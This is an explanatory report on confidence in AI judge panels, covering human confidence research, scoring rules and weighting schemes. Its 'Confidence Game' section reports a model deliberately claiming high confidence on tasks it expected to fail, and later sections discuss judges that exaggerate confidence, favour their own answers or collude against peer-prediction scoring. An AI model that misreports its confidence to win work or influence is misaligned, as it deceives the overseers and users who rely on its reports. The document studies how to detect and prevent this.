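People often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Thomas and McFadyen (1995), in *The Confidence Heuristic*, used game theory to justify it. When two people want the same outcome but have different information, each can speak as confidently as their evidence warrants, and the less confident one can defer. Neither has a reason to bluff, so following the more confident person is sensible.

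The habit persists when the confidence is unjustified. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave overconfident, extreme estimates. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the later experiments showed that his confidence made him seem more knowledgeable.

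Advisers can profit from claiming more confidence than they have. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which people sold advice. The advisers' overconfidence helped them sell, and competing with other advisers made them more overconfident.

Audiences do punish misplaced confidence once they can see it. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people assess witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, people first found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about something else they did that day, which the confident witness had been sure of, and they now found the unconfident witness more credible. In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people rely on confidence when they know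 nothing else about a witness, but override it once they have evidence of how well the witness's confidence matches the facts.

A difference in feedback probably explains why the two sets of results differ. Evidence about calibration was easy to use in the witness experiments, where a single error discredited the confident witness. Comparing an adviser's estimates with the outcomes of many stocks takes much more work. Overseers of AI panels usually face an even harder task, because they use judges on items whose right answers they don't know. Without a set of known answers, an overseer can't tell that a 95% confidence rating from Mistral-Nemo is less reliable than one from GPT-4.1.

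Punishing people for overconfidence does not reliably make them more modest. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, ran four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made the same judgments privately, even after the recipients of their advice had punished them for it. Their public confidence exceeded their private beliefs, so they had not deceived themselves. They inflated their confidence when others would assess their competence and looking competent served their interests. Van Zant suggests the tactic may be so habitual that people keep using it after it stops working. A language model trained on human writing might reproduce that habit without any incentive, though the experiments did not test this.

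### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues, in a paper from October 2026, analyse and test an AI agent that gets work by sounding confident. A user has a task worth 1.00. She can do it herself, which costs 0.50 and always succeeds, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. In the experiment, the agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. Only the agent knows which kind of task it has, and it reports either high or low confidence. The user should delegate only if she thinks the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

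The agent receives the fee whether or not it succeeds, so its only reason for restraint is the next round. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it draws easy tasks. She learns about both from its reports and results, but she sees a result only when she delegates.

Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believes that even self-interested agents report honestly, she takes every high report to mean an easy task. Since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she blames any failure on bad luck and doesn't penalize the agent for it. An agent with a hard task can then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it fails.

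The amount of bluffing depends on how secure the agent's reputation is. Against a user who delegates only after high reports, an agent that would keep her trust after a failure always bluffs. If one failure would lose her trust, the agent compares the fee now with the fee in the next round. Let δ be the weight it puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next. It bluffs on every hard task when

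δ > (1 − 0.15)(1 − δ)

which means δ above 0.46. This has the same form as g > (1 − p)L, with the current fee as the gain and the next one as the penalty. A more patient agent still bluffs some of the time, because if it stopped completely the user would again treat failures as bad luck.

An agent can also report low confidence on an easy task, because the user learns nothing about an agent she turns down. In equilibrium, this happens only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

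Arghal and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They told it whether each task was easy or hard, so any false report came from the incentive and not from poor self-knowledge. They varied the user's beliefs and the value of δ to create 100 situations, and collected about 4,000 reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones.

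The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the trusted situations with the highest δ, it bluffed 72% of the time, whereas an ideal player would always bluff. Part of the shortfall arose because the model underestimated the chance that the user would delegate. Before each report, it had to state the payoff it expected from each option. Where the user was certain to delegate, those payoffs implied only a 68% chance of delegation on average. When it stated a higher payoff for one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

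Low reports remained reliable. Suppose half of the tasks are hard and every agent follows the model's measured behaviour. After a low report, the chance of success is about 18%, close to the true 15% for hard tasks. After a high report, it is about 60% instead of 85%, just too low for the user to delegate. Likewise, an overseer who suspects a judge of bluffing can discount its high confidence and still believe it when it reports low confidence.

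The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice maths questions, without telling it the chance of success. They asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game, which gave 1,088 paired results. The gap between average confidence and accuracy doubled in the game, from 0.096 to 0.192.

| | Asked plainly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
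| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Reports at a multiple of 10% | 10% | 94% |

Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. The researchers could not find out why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer outputs or removed the instruction to reason about the game. The loss of discrimination holds whatever the reason, and it matters more to an overseer, who could easily correct for a uniform rise in confidence. More than half of the reports within the game were exactly 100%. This fits the prediction that self-interested experts reveal which way they lean but not how strongly, though a tendency to round numbers could produce the same pattern.

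The researchers calculated that a user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the agent misreports would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

The experiment shows what a model does when a prompt gives it a reason and permission to bluff. The instructions told gpt-oss-120b to maximise its payoff, described it as "strategic", and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The rate of false high reports also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions, and the headline figure comes from the version with the lowest rate.

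The setting also differs from a panel because a single agent seeks work from a user who could do it herself, whereas a judge competes with other judges that have seen the same item. The other judges' verdicts give the overseer some evidence of whether a judge is bluffing, even when the overseer doesn't know the right answer. But rivalry could also strengthen the motive to bluff, as it did among Radzevick and Moore's advisers.

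### When an AI judge would have a motive

A judge may have a stake in the item it evaluates, as when a model grades its own answer against a competitor's. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself higher than human voters did, though that preference need not have been deliberate. But if a model did favour its own answers, or had instructions to promote one company's product, confidence weighting would let it give its biased verdicts more influence by claiming more confidence. In the medical example, the overseer should find out whether the judge that prefers B with 97% confidence also wrote B. A judge with this motive would exaggerate only where it had a stake, so it could still have an excellent record on neutral test items.

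Developers can also give a judge a reason to overstate its confidence by rewarding it when the panel's final decision matches its verdict. They might do this because they regard the decision as the best available estimate of the truth. Suppose the reward is 1 for each match. If the panel weights verdicts by confidence, the judge can earn more reward by claiming more confidence, because that makes the decision more likely to match its verdict. Training would reinforce the higher claims even if no one had told the judge how the panel works. A marketplace that sends each item to the most confident judge and pays per item would put similar pressure on the companies that supply judges.

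Selection can inflate confidence even when no judge has a motive to exaggerate. Suppose 100 judges are equally accurate, and their average stated confidence varies around 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If an overseer keeps the ten most confident judges, their stated confidence will average about 94%, but they will be no more accurate than the other 90. If developers then copy those ten judges' prompts and training, the next group will start from the higher average. Selecting judges this way could easily have kept Mistral-Nemo, the least accurate of the 14 judges that Tian and colleagues tested.

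### Training that favours sounding sure

General-purpose models may learn to overstate their confidence during training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Models trained on those scores stated higher confidence after training than before. The experiments used small models that are now old, and the paper proposed changes to training that reduced the effect, so the size of the bias may be quite different in current models. The same bias could still arise wherever people or reward models prefer answers that sound sure.

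*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes a related problem in how developers grade models. Most of the popular benchmarks it examines give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the penalty for a confident error in the earlier formula is zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance scores none, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know.

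They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for errors to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This agrees with the penalty table above, where a bluffer at the 90% cut-off gains 1 point and loses 10 when wrong, a net loss of 9.

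This evidence comes from models that answer questions, so it applies only indirectly to judges. A benchmark that penalizes "I don't know" teaches a model to commit to an answer, which differs from teaching it to write "95%" beside that answer. Leng and colleagues' result is more relevant because it concerns stated confidence. Neither finding shows that a model raises its confidence to gain influence.

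Most deployed judges have no obvious reason to exaggerate their confidence. An ordinary judge receives a grading prompt, returns a verdict and gains nothing if the overseer adopts it. It usually has no information about how the overseer will combine the verdicts. Tian and colleagues' judges were heavily overconfident under these conditions, and in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, showing each model's bets to its opponent hardly changed the bets. Even in the Confidence Game, half of the final gap between confidence and accuracy was already there when the researchers asked the questions plainly. Feigned confidence therefore probably explains little of the overconfidence measured in judges so far.

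The right remedy still depends on the cause of the overconfidence. If a judge reports 95% when it is right 70% of the time, an overseer can fit a curve to past verdicts and read 95% as 70%. That correction works as long as the judge's habit stays the same. But if training rewards the judge for influence, the judge will adapt to the correction. When the overseer discounts 95%, further training will push the judge towards 99%, and once it reports the maximum on every item, no curve can separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

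An overseer can check for this by borrowing the design of Arghal and colleagues' second experiment and giving a judge the same items twice, once with an ordinary grading prompt and once with a note that more confident verdicts will count for more. If confidence rises in the second run without a gain in accuracy, the judge is responding to the incentive. The check would miss a judge that learned in training to exaggerate everywhere, because its confidence would be inflated in both runs.

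## Scoring rules that make honest confidence pay

With a fixed penalty for confident errors, an overseer learns only whether a judge's confidence is above some cut-off. To learn how confident the judge is, the overseer can use a proper scoring rule, which gives a judge its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. The overseer has to learn the right answer to an item before scoring the judge's report on it.

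### Why the honest report scores best

Suppose a judge reports confidence q in its verdict. Its Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the verdict is right and q² if it is wrong. If the judge believes that its chance of being right is p, it expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Both sides multiply out to p − 2pq + q². The judge's report, q, does not affect p(1 − p), so the expected penalty is lowest when the judge reports honestly and q equals p. Any other report adds (q − p)², the square of the misstatement. A judge that believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.21 + 0.25² = 0.2725 if it reports 95%.

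The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives a penalty of −ln q for a right verdict and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It penalizes near-certain errors much more heavily. Absolute loss, which gives a penalty of 1 − q for a right verdict and q for a wrong one, is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. The table shows the expected penalties for a judge whose actual confidence is 70%.

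| Reported confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

Under absolute loss, this judge does best by claiming certainty.

The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. Reporting 80% when the judge's actual estimate is 70% adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, so a small outside benefit can outweigh it. If the judge also gains g per unit of confidence it reports, and the overseer multiplies the Brier penalty by k, the judge's best report is p + g/(2k), where p is its actual estimate. With g = 0.2 and an estimate of 70%, the best report is 80% when k = 1 and 71% when k = 10.

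### Turning scores into weights

Over many items, an overseer can use the scores to set each judge's influence. In the standard weighted majority algorithm, every judge starts with a weight of 1. After each item, the overseer multiplies each judge's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the judge's penalty on that item and η, the learning rate, is less than one half. On the next item, the overseer uses these weights to average the judges' probabilities and picks the answer whose average is above 50%.

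In the medical example, two judges give answer A a 60% chance of being better and the third gives it 3%. If η is 0.4 and an expert later confirms that B was better, the Brier penalties are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.0009. The new weights are then 0.856, 0.856 and 0.9996, and the third judge's share of the total rises from 33.3% to 36.9%. If A was better, the penalties are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.94, and the third judge's share falls to 25.0%, a loss more than twice as large as its gain for being confident and right.

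The effect builds up over repeated items. Suppose two judges give identical verdicts and are right on 70% of items, but one always reports 70% confidence and the other 95%. The honest judge has 2.4 times the other's weight after 20 items and about 80 times after 100. Weighting the judges by the log-odds of their reported confidence would have given the exaggerating judge 3.5 times the honest one's influence.

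### When judges value their weight

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) consider experts that each try to maximise their expected weight after the next item. They prove that a weight update keeps these experts honest exactly when the factor by which it multiplies each expert's weight is itself a proper score. The standard algorithm meets this condition when it uses the Brier penalty, also called quadratic loss. The result holds even if experts collude to maximise their combined weight.

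The algorithm fails with absolute loss. An expert that believes an event has probability b expects its weight to change by η(2b − 1) for each unit it adds to its report, so it maximizes its expected weight by reporting 0 if b is below one half and 1 if b is above one half. In one of the paper's examples, one expert believes 49% and another believes 100%. Their average belief is nearly 75%, but they report 0 and 1, which the algorithm treats as a tie.

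The choice of scoring rule matters in practice because FiveThirtyEight, which combined opinion polls, rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss. When the overseer's own errors are also measured by absolute loss and the experts are honest, the standard algorithm's total loss is at most about twice the best expert's. With selfish experts, its worst-case loss is at least four times the best expert's. An update based on the spherical score, another proper rule, lowers that worst case to at most about 3.4 times. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that no deterministic update of this kind that rewards honest reporting can lower it to twice the best expert's loss.

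Their result assumes that an expert cares about its raw weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that influence is relative, since doubling every expert's weight changes no one's influence. If experts care about their share of the total weight, even the Brier penalty doesn't ensure that honest reporting is best for them. Suppose one judge believes that A has a 50% chance of being better, while two others say 0%. If A wins, the others lose a lot of weight, so whatever weight the first judge keeps is a larger share of the total. With η = 0.4, it maximises its expected share by reporting about 53%. The distortion is small here, but it favours whichever answer the other judges consider unlikely.

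Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, had already studied shares and, as Ban and colleagues note, found that experts report honestly only if they value weight logarithmically. Their rule multiplies each judge's weight by the probability that judge gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a judge values the logarithm of the ratio between its own weight and everyone else's combined. Reporting confidence q then adds ln q to that value if the judge is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, and the judge can't affect the rest. It therefore maximises the value by maximising its logarithmic score. Developers who train judges on their influence could reward this logarithm instead of the share itself.

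### Staking weight on a report

Freeman and colleagues' own solution keeps judges honest about shares without assuming that they value them logarithmically. It comes from wagering mechanisms, in which people bet on their forecasts and the most accurate ones collect money from the rest. Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, introduced the version it uses, weighted-score wagering. Each judge stakes weight, and the overseer redistributes the stakes according to how each judge's penalty compares with the average. In Freeman and colleagues' update, a judge with share π gets a new share of

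π × (1 − η(ℓ − L))

where L is the average penalty weighted by the judges' shares. The new shares always add up to one, so the overseer never has to rescale them, and rescaling was what distorted the incentive. A judge's own penalty enters L too, but its new share still falls in a straight line as that penalty rises. The lowest expected penalty therefore brings the highest expected share.

In the medical example with η = 0.4, the third judge's share rises from 33.3% to 36.5% if B was better and falls to 26.4% if A was. The standard update gives similar results. The method's total penalty exceeds that of the best single judge by at most 2√(T ln K), where T is the number of items and K the number of judges. For three judges and 1,000 items, that is at most about 0.066 per item. On forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, the method did almost as well as the standard algorithm.

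*On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) finds that any honest update in this broad class must amount to a wager of this kind. It also notes that Hedge, a popular algorithm that multiplies weights by exp(−ηℓ), is not honest even when experts care only about their raw weight.

Weighted-score wagering can reward a judge that knows nothing. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when others disagree, a participant can bet on a range of predictions and profit whatever happens. Suppose two judges report 10% and 90% for A, and a third reports 50%. Whichever answer is right, the first two have an average penalty of 0.41 and the third has a penalty of 0.25, so the third judge's share grows from 33.3% to 34.8%. This is fair to the extent that the other two were overconfident, but the overseer should not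 take the larger share as a sign of expertise.

A provider might also enter several copies of a judge to collect more weight. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that participants in a Brier-based mechanism gain nothing by splitting their stake among several identities. An overseer who gives every new judge the same starting weight loses this protection.

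Freeman and colleagues prove honesty only for judges that look one item ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that keeps judges honest when they care about any later round and still approaches the best judge's average performance. The method selects judges partly at random and assumes that they treat the items as independent.

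### Contests for a single prize

A proper scoring rule no longer makes honesty the best strategy if only the judge with the best score is rewarded. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in which two forecasters believe that an event has probabilities of 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. Reporting anything above 90% would let the first forecaster win whenever the event happens, raising their estimated chance of winning to 80%.

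In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed that forecasters who care about beating each other should typically push their reports towards 0 or 1, even when they also receive a proper score. This makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. An overseer can recover good probabilities only by correcting for the exaggeration.

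This happens in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then looked for the submission most likely to win a prize. Developers who tune their judges to win such a contest will likewise produce exaggerated confidence.

No contest without randomness can make honesty strictly best, because it has a finite number of possible winners and infinitely many possible reports. Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery. They build on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who pay each forecaster according to how its score compares with the others' average. For two forecasters, the first one's chance of winning is

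½ × (1 + S₁ − S₂)

where S is 1 minus the Brier penalty. In the example, by its own beliefs, the forecaster at 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if it is honest and 49.4% if it reports 95%. The drawback is that on one event the lottery is nearly a coin toss. With many independent events, the overseer can hold a lottery for each and select the forecaster that wins most of them. The chance of selecting the most accurate one then approaches certainty as the number of events grows.

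### Judges with a stake in the decision

A judge may also care which answer the overseer picks. Suppose the judge believes that B has a 40% chance of being better, and the overseer picks whichever answer is above 50%. Reporting 51% for B adds 0.11², or 0.0121, to the judge's expected Brier penalty. If having B chosen is worth more than that to the judge, it gains by misreporting. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* proposes compensation payments that offset the expert's interest, so that the expert's total reward behaves like a proper score, but the overseer would have to know what the judge stands to gain.

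Even a judge with no such interest can improve its score by steering the decision if the overseer learns the outcome only after following its advice. Suppose a judge reports the chance that a piece of code is correct, and the overseer runs the code only if the report is at least 60%. The judge receives no penalty for rejected code, because that code never runs. A judge that believes 70% expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if it says so and none if it says 59%. Rewarding the judge with 1 minus the Brier penalty whenever the code runs creates the opposite incentive, to get code approved. A judge that believes 40% would then get nothing by saying so and 0.72 on average by saying 60%.

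The overseer can fix this by testing a random tenth of the rejected code and multiplying those scores by ten. On average, rejected code then counts as much as accepted code. But a few items will carry very large penalties, so the overseer will need longer to tell good judges from lucky ones.

### Scores as training rewards

Developers can also use proper scores to train a model, which changes how it reports confidence instead of discounting what it reports. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer a question, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a reward of

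1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

The score is the usual point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. Without that point, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that confidence honestly, it scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

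The logarithmic score lacks this guarantee because its penalty has no upper limit. If it were combined with one point for a right answer, a judge with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence than by making an honest attempt. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score but avoided this problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence figure.

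The next table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, and Rewarding Doubt with the untrained model. The second row and the bottom two show results on kinds of questions that were not in the training.

| Method and test | Calibration error, comparison | Calibration error, trained | AUROC, comparison | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
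| RLCR, six new test sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt, MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Both methods nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little or no loss of accuracy. Discrimination also improved on new questions, but calibration transferred less well. Calibration error on new test sets still averaged 21 points, which is large, and training did not reduce it at all on CommonsenseQA. The experiments used question-answering models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so results could be quite different for a large model trained as a judge.

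Most of the improvement in calibration in Damani and colleagues' experiment came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also sampled several answers per question from the trained model. Even though these answers came from a single model trained for calibration, a vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than adopting the most confident answer. The weighted vote was also more accurate than a plain majority vote.

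Some newer rewards are not proper, so they do not necessarily give the model a reason to be calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes one that penalises the absolute gap between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and another that directly rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

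*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* applied this kind of training to groups of models that answer a question together. Its reward combines a point for a right answer with a logarithmic score for stated confidence. During training, the models see one another's confidence so they can learn when to defer. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions left out of the training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a majority vote without debate. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 35.0%, compared with 33.5%.

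Much of that gain may come from learning to combine answers. The researchers also trained models without the confidence reward and started their debates from deliberately varied answers. With the same varied start, adding the confidence reward raised GPQA accuracy only from 35.0% to 35.2% for Llama and from 35.3% to 36.1% for Qwen. On ARC-Challenge, the other test set left out of training, it added 2.2 points for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen.

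### Scoring without the right answer

Judges evaluate many items whose correct answer is never known. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another AI judge could supply the correctness signal for training. The trained model would then learn how likely that judge is to agree with it, even when that judge is wrong.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a judge on how well its report predicts another judge's report. Suppose two judges check code that is equally likely to be correct or faulty, and each assesses it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. The second judge then has a 68% chance of approving the code if the first finds no bug, and a 32% chance if the first finds one. The overseer converts the first judge's verdict into one of these predictions and gives it a Brier penalty based on what the second judge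 reports. If the second judge is honest, the first judge's expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest verdict and 0.35 for a dishonest one.

Honesty is a judge's best strategy only if the other judge is also honest. If both approve everything, each gets a penalty of 0.10, less than half the penalty when both are honest, and the overseer learns nothing. Judges could arrive at this without communicating, for example if they are copies of one model trained on the same reward.

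Peer prediction also penalises a judge for seeing what others miss. In the medical example, suppose the overseer uses the same two predictions, and the third judge has noticed the wrong dosage but expects 80% of judges to overlook it and choose A. If the third judge honestly votes for B, the overseer predicts only a 32% chance that another judge will choose A, so the third judge's expected penalty is 0.39. If it votes for A, its expected penalty is 0.17.

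The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, handles this case better. As in the surprisingly popular method, each judge gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The judge earns the logarithm of the ratio of its answer's actual vote share to the average predicted share, plus a score for the accuracy of its prediction. In the earlier example, people expected about 75% of the group to vote "true", but only 70% did when the statement was false. Those who voted "true" would earn ln(0.70/0.75) = −0.07 for their answer, and those who voted "false" would earn ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.18, despite being in the minority.

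Prelec's proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. On a panel of three, the scores would be very noisy. Judges could also coordinate. If they all swapped "true" and "false" in both their answers and their predictions, they would get exactly the same scores as honest judges. And if every judge holds the same misconception and expects the others to hold it, the answers match the predictions and the scores don't reveal the error.

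A related problem is that judges who share information may each be rewarded for repeating the same evidence. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) reward experts for explanations that improve a supervisor's forecast. If an explanation moves the supervisor from 60% to 80% for A and A turns out to be right, the expert earns ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. If A is wrong, the expert loses ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. A later expert who repeats the explanation earns nothing because the supervisor's forecast doesn't change. The basic method scores forecasts against the eventual outcome, though Srinivasan and colleagues also discuss an extension for questions without a known answer.

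An overseer who can establish the truth for even a few items can more simply mix them in with the rest and score judges only on those few. As long as the judges can't tell which items count, they do best by reporting their honest confidence on every item.

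## Weights earned by past accuracy

An overseer who mixes in labelled items to keep judges honest can also use those items to set the judges' weights. Each judge is weighted by how often it is right on them, and the confidence it reports is ignored.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Li turns the count into a weight with a small change to the log-odds formula. If a judge was right on c of n labelled items, its weight is

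log((c + 1) / (n − c + 1))

Adding 1 to each count keeps the weight finite for a judge that has made no mistakes and modest for one with a short record. A judge that is right on 3 out of 3 items gets a weight of 1.39, while one that is right on 30 out of 30 gets 3.43.

Suppose three judges have each evaluated 50 labelled items and now compare answers A and B to a new question.

| Judge | Right out of 50 | Weight | Verdict | Contribution to A |
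|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 35 | 0.81 | A | +0.81 |
| Y | 30 | 0.39 | B | −0.39 |
| Z | 10 | −1.32 | B | +1.32 |

The total is 1.74 in favour of A, which gives A a probability of 85%. Z's vote for B counts towards A because Z is usually wrong. A majority vote would pick B. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy would also pick B, by 0.80 to 0.70. If all three judges voted for A, the total would be −0.12, which is very weak evidence for B.

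A judge that is right 30% of the time is in theory as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the overseer can reverse its votes, but the overseer first needs to know why it is so often wrong. Mistral-Nemo's 20% accuracy on JudgeBench, for example, may come from a scoring rule that counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, in which case reversing its votes would not make it right 80% of the time. Li recommends removing judges whose accuracy is more than two standard errors below 50%, even though the formula could use them. For Z, that cut-off is 39%.

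### Keeping or dropping the weak judges

Many developers keep only the most accurate judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (May 2026), Li argues against this when the overseer needs a probability and not just a winner. Li used half of each test set to count the judges' correct verdicts and to fit a curve that recalibrates the panel's combined probability, then tested the result on the other half. The table gives the log loss, the average logarithmic penalty on the panel's probability.

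| Test set | Pairs of answers | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel had the lower loss on all four sets. Li also proves that if the overseer knows every judge's error rates exactly, adding a judge never makes the best possible forecast worse on average, because the overseer can give the new judge zero weight.

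A weak judge usually helps by showing which verdicts are doubtful. Suppose two judges that are each right 80% of the time both choose A. If the judges' errors are independent, A has a 94% chance of being correct. A third judge that is right 60% of the time cannot change the decision, but it raises that chance to 96% if it agrees and lowers it to 91% if it disagrees. An overseer can use that difference to decide which items to send to a person.

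Without the recalibrating curve, dropping weak judges worked better.

| Rule | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all judges | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| All judges, weighted by record | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Best five judges, weighted by record | 79.3% | 95.9% |

The formula adds up 38 or 104 votes as if they were independent, so many weak judges that share an error can outvote the few good ones. This assumption also makes the panel far too confident. On JudgeBench, the full panel's log loss before recalibration was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always reporting 50%. An overseer who only needs a winner should therefore consider dropping the weakest judges.

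The recalibrated figures are suspiciously good. A log loss of 0.012 means the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 99%. Recalibration also raised the weighted panel's accuracy on JudgeBench from 74% to 99.9%, and the plain majority vote's from 70% to 100%. A curve that rescales probabilities leaves the items in nearly the same order, so it should not correct a quarter of the verdicts on a balanced test. One likely explanation is that the right answer had the same code in every pair, so the curve could learn the code instead of the judges' reliability. If so, the comparison between 0.006 and 0.013 is weak evidence about real panels, though Li's proof does not depend on it.

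### How many labels the weights need

A judge that is right on 40 of 50 labelled items could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 69% to 91%, which puts its ideal weight between 0.8 and 2.3. More elaborate rules need more labels. The most flexible rule is a table that records how often A was right after each pattern of verdicts. It could capture the earlier case of two code checkers whose split vote was better evidence than two approvals. But with seven judges and two possible verdicts, the table has 128 rows, and many will have few or no labelled items.

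*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler rules, including weights based on each judge's record. The comparison used seven judges, four test sets and between 20 and 800 labels to fit each rule. The simpler rules had lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In artificial data where the right answer depended on a combination of six judges' verdicts, the table did better once the labels covered every combination, with its error falling from 0.224 to 0.061.

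Their results on real data are much more modest than Li's. On LLMBar, the simpler rules reached a squared error of 0.186 with 300 labels, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 50%. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, 400 labels reduced the error only to 0.232. Their panel was much smaller than Li's, but Li's additional judges seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### Weights that change with the item

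A judge with a fixed weight has the same influence on questions it judges poorly as on those it judges well. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo that predicts how reliable each judge will be on each item. It ignores the judge's stated confidence and bases its predictions on features of the text being evaluated, such as its length, readability, topic and, for a summary, how much it compresses its source.

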